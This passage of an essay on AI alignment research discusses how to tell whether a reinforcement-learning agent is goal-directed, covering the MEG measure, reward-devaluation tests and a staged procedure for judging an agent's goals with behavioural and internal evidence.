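Several commenters on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* doubt that a goal requires a model. One cites AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, model-free agents that play complex video games and seem fairly goal-directed, and regards goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The same commenter describes a program that gets out of a maze by following the right-hand wall. It reliably reaches the exit in mazes without loops, but contains no map.

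The post's author replies that this depends on where the rule came from, because an agent that learned the rule might have inferred it from a model of mazes. The disagreement also reflects two meanings of "goal-directed". The wall follower is goal-directed in the sense that its behaviour reliably leads to the exit, from many starting points and after many changes to the maze. But it would walk to the exit just as reliably if the exit had become worthless, so by the psychologists' criteria it fails the test of desire.

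### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure that doesn't require the agent to contain a model. It captures how much better an observer can predict the agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility $U$ than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice among $|A|$ actions, it is

$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log\frac{1}{|A|}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta U(s,a)}$$

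The number $\beta$ allows for different levels of competence. A mouse that can go left or right and always goes toward the cheese scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. One that goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

In the lobby before devaluation, this measure gives 0.69 to any agent that always turns left, whether from habit or by planning. After devaluation, an agent that still always turns left gets the same score for the new rewards. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rates always picking the worst option as just as directed as always picking the best, and they suggest a version that gives a negative score to always picking the worst.

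Pooling choices from before and after the change works better. With equal numbers of each, an agent that always turns left scores only about 0.02 for the prizes' current worth, while one that always picks the better door scores 0.69.

The score also depends on which variables the observer measures. Any agent that never acts at random gets a perfect score for the goal of performing the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence about the variables the observer chose, and a low score doesn't show that the agent has no goal.

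Langosco and colleagues compare how well an agent's route is explained by seeking some square in the grid and by following a fixed policy. In a small test, the probability that the agent was seeking a square was 0.9999 for a route to the goal's old location and 0.07 for a route on which it got stuck after starting somewhere new. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they don't formally define how low.

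Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss two other approaches in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Everitt and colleagues first measure what an agent can do, then compare its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities. This could distinguish an agent that can't find the other door from one that can but doesn't. Xu and Rivera train classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity, using networks trained with different kinds of reward.

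Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs to cheese might seek this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and an observer can always divide the possibilities more finely. They conclude that a score shows how well a chosen description fits the agent. This is a good reason to list the outcomes the agent might be seeking before a test. The test still isn't arbitrary, because the tester can rule out some of these outcomes by offering cream cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand.

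### A procedure for judging an agent

A judge should first write down the claim being tested and the alternatives to it. The lobby agent, for example, might be pursuing prize A, the end of hall A, anything near red wallpaper, or reward. The judge should then confirm that the agent has learned the new value and that this information could affect its choice. The table lists the evidence needed for increasingly strong claims, and each claim also requires the evidence for those above it.

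| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome's worth affects the choice | The agent passes reward revaluation and the comparison group doesn't change, including in a building with the wallpaper swapped | None needed |
| The choice also depends on what the action leads to | The agent switches doors when the link changes and the worth stays the same | None needed |
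| The agent seeks this outcome and not a companion | Its choices follow the prize when the prize, place and wallpaper move separately | None needed |
| The agent can pursue the outcome in new ways | It passes policy revaluation with an option it rarely chose in training | None needed |
| An internal state stands for the outcome and its worth, and causes the choice | All of the above | Changing that state changes choices in the way a real change in worth would |

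Testing the last claim requires finding activity inside the agent that tracks the prize's value, then changing that activity while the agent is in the lobby. Researchers have changed a Sokoban agent's planned route this way, but not the value it assigns to an outcome.

If an edit meant to lower the worth an agent assigns to prize A makes it turn right, the edit may have changed a representation of worth or just triggered a right turn. The judge can distinguish these by swapping which hall leads to which prize, letting the agent learn the new layout and repeating the edit. An edit that lowers the worth of prize A should now make the agent turn left, while one that only triggers right turns will still make it turn right. Lowering the worth of prize A should also not change the agent's choices between other prizes.

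After a failure, the judge gives the agent the prizes' correct worth first and then the correct layout. If the agent passes once it has the new worth, it had failed to learn or retrieve that worth. If it has both and still turns left, the judge should move prize A and see whether the agent follows it. An agent that follows prize A is seeking something the devaluation didn't change, while one that keeps turning left is probably acting from habit.
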